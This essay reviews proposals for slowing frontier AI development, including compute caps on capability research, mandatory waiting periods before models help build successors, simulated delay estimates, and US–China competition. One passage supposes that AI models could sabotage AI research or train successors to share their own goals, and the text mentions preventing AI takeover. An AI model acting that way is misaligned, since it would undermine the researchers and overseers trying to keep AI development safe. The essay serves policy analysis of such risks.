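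Limits on the speed of AI development can also appeal to people who dislike safety regulation. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that slower progress would give people time to adapt, so governments would need fewer other rules. For example, security teams might finish repairing the flaws that Claude Mythos exposed before an equally capable open-weight model appeared. Leicht thinks slower development could even suit technology enthusiasts, because politicians are most likely to crack down on AI if it moves too fast for them.

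But Leicht warns that companies can easily get around limits on computing power. A company might describe capability research as safety research, or use undeclared computing power. To check for this, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publish the totals. An outside auditor would verify them.

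Their illustrative breakdown, with a cap of 20%, shows where the computing power would go:

| Use of computing power | No cap | 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the supplements to the proposal, Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic method. They argue that further checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company with a 15% cap might really be using 21% for capability research.

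Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to spend perhaps 25% of their computing power on research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. This would avoid some arguments about what counts as safety research, because a company would gain little from passing off capability research as safety research if its competitors could read it.

A waiting period needs different checks. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) suggests that developers send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each version of a model. Developers could then use that version only for safety tests until the wait was over. The wait would start at 10 days and might grow to 90, since some faults in more capable models, such as those involving groups of agents or long tasks, take longer to appear. An auditor could allow early use of one version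 in an emergency, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, proposes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that companies be required to release each model to the public, and that no model help build its successor until people have used it for at least 90 days. Public use could reveal rare faults that a small group of testers would miss, but it would also expose many more people to those faults.

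Unlike caps on computing power, longer waits before companies use new models for AI research would also delay when models could sabotage that research or train their successors to share their own goals. Lifland and colleagues favour a wait of perhaps nine months after a model finishes training. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean conclude that a cap slows progress sooner, but a wait has more lasting benefits. Ignoring politics, they would use both.

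### How much delay each rule would produce

Members of the AI Futures Project have used the group's model of AI progress to estimate what waiting periods would achieve. Lifland gives median delays for two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate delays to superintelligence.

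| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The estimates are consistent, but they come from the same model, so they don't confirm one another. They are also uncertain, because Lifland's figures are the middle of wide ranges. He assumed that the 60 to 90 day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

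The delays are short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working during a wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If each new model would make research 20% faster, researchers would get as much done in a 60-day wait as they would have in 50 days with the new model, so they would lose only 10 days. Twelve such waits, one after another, would delay research by 120 days.

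Anthropic has promised to try the shorter wait on "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the details, Häggström changed the 50 to 85.

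Anthropic also said it would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. Other research continues during the delay, so the company can presumably start the run with better methods.

Limits on computing power could achieve much more. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in capability caused by AI improving AI) by a year. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a company cut capability research from 64% to 15% of its computing power, and its total computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, capability research would regain its original computing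 power after about twelve and a half months. The delay would be somewhat shorter because the company would keep making progress in the meantime.

Amodei hopes to gain at least a year, but the proposed waits are much shorter. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use the time to set up a more lasting system.

### Why delay is not the same as safety

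These simulations estimate how much later AI would reach each milestone, but they don't estimate how much the delay would reduce the danger AI poses at that point. As in Gan's models, the effect on risk depends on what people learn during the delay and how dangerous existing AI systems are in the meantime.

The timing of the delay also matters. If Lifland's medians are right, a 60 to 90 day waiting rule would add about two months before AI research is fully automated and one and a half to three months afterward. The later delay would come when models were most capable, which in Gan's scenario is the worst time to wait unless researchers are learning quickly.

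A wait could also reduce risk by giving testers time to finish their work before the model helps to build its successors. A 14-day wait might be just long enough for METR to evaluate a model's time horizon, and a 90-day wait for a review of private evidence like the one it did at Anthropic. If such a test found a serious fault and the developer fixed it, the benefit could be large even though the wait delayed superintelligence by only a month or so. But a fixed wait doesn't provide this benefit if testers don't get access to the model, or if the developer is free to use it afterwards whatever they find. That is a reason to combine a waiting period with a rule that can block a dangerous model.

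### Larger jumps and unexamined small steps

A slowdown can lead to a larger jump in capability later. If chips accumulate during a pause (the compute overhang mentioned earlier), testers may face a much bigger jump when training resumes. Research ideas can accumulate too. Anna Wang's proposal lets companies keep training a model while they wait to use it, partly because researchers would otherwise save up improvements and apply them all at once.

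A regulator can reduce this danger by ending the slowdown gradually. Larsen and Dean's cap also keeps the chips serving customers rather than sitting idle. A company would have to give up revenue to move them back to research, though it could still do so quickly if the cap suddenly disappeared. Under a nine-month wait, the company already has better models that it isn't allowed to use for research, and it could switch to them immediately if the rule ended overnight.

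Amodei's waiting period would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by releasing a series of minor upgrades. Suppose the rule covers any improvement of 20 points or more on some index. A company that improved its model by 10 points a month would never have to wait if it compared each version only with the previous one.

Anna Wang closes this loophole by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait. The company's second upgrade would then be 20 points above that model and would have to wait. Her approach still requires a reliable measure of capability, and a company could underestimate its own model. Wang would therefore penalise developers that wrongly say a model is exempt. If the rule covers only larger improvements, it will produce less delay than in Lifland's simulations.

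### Whether development could start again

Some people fear that a pause would last far longer than intended. The forum user wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that AI advances because chips get better and investors keep putting in more money. Better chips come with general technological progress, but investment depends on momentum, so restarting could be difficult if a pause frightened investors. On this view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, because people would go on dying of causes it might have prevented.

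In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace considers it far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping AI too much. She argues that a technology this valuable would be hard to forget, and compares the worry about stopping too much to that of a person on fire who refuses help because they might never get warm again.

Grace's reply is a strong answer to the fear of a permanent halt, but a weaker one to the fear of a delay of ten or twenty years. The main harm from such a delay would be lost benefits. A slow restart would add to the danger from AI only if the existing models were already dangerous or if the pause also disrupted safety work.

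The objection also has less force against rules that let companies keep selling AI. Under Larsen and Dean's 20% cap, the share of computing power used to serve customers would rise from 19% to 51%, which might attract investors. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the training delay. Investors don't seem to have taken the delays as a sign that the boom was over, though the delays were small and one morning's trading is weak evidence.

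In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) of the research group Forethought suggests that a slower pace might lose little time overall. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. A company that avoided such setbacks might progress as fast as one that rushed. In that case, though, the slower pace would not give safety researchers extra years, and its benefit would come from doing the work more carefully.

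### Rivals that keep going

The hardest objection to answer is that a careful developer may slow down while a careless one catches up. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the technology analyst Dan Wang estimates that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. If the United States alone took the extra year or two that Amodei wants, it could lose that lead. For the same reason, Lifland thinks a slowdown long enough to make the risk very small probably requires an international agreement.

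Parrack replies that the American advantage lies mainly in computing power. The United States has about nine times as much as China (Dan Wang estimates about seven), but a single leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would let the American laboratory do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. It could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety and security, then match the Chinese laboratory's pace with a fraction of its own computing power.

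This leaves room for a moderate slowdown, but perhaps not for the one Larsen and Dean propose. Suppose both laboratories start by using 64% of their computing power for capability research. Parrack suggests the American laboratory might use twice as much computing power for research as its rival, which would let it cut its research share to about 37%. If it cut that share to 15%, it would have about 18% less computing power for research than the Chinese laboratory. The United States would still have far more computing power for running AI in its economy and armed forces, which Parrack considers a large advantage even if the two countries' models were equally good.

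Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and the United States didn't. If one American laboratory had 3.5 times the computing power of each of four equal Chinese laboratories, the four together would have slightly more than the American one. The argument also depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips from China.

Chinese AI progress depends partly on American progress. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. Parrack adds that a lead means little if another country can steal a model overnight, and that a slower pace would give American laboratories time to protect themselves. If security doesn't improve, theft could cancel out the time a slowdown is meant to gain.

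People who accept that the lead is limited still disagree about when to use it. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues against a careful company stopping on its own regardless of what its rivals do. If a global pause proves impossible, he proposes that careful companies keep their lead until AI is close to superintelligence, then stop together for as long as the lead lasts and use the models they have by then for alignment research. He admits that this plan is dangerous. It is similar to Bostrom's case for a late pause, and it depends on companies recognising the right moment, which Westover's cliff comparison gives reason to doubt.

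The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander argues against a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company halt its capability research and move the staff to alignment and products. The company would start training again if its pause didn't persuade others to join. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. It could then adapt the definition as other companies and countries joined.

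Under Irving's plan, a company would risk only part of its lead to find out whether rivals would follow. Alexander's supporters might prefer a promise to pause only if others do. Irving replies that such promises aren't always easier to obtain, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. His own plan has some of the same difficulty, because a company that had paused would still have to decide from similar evidence whether its rivals were about to follow or whether it should resume training.
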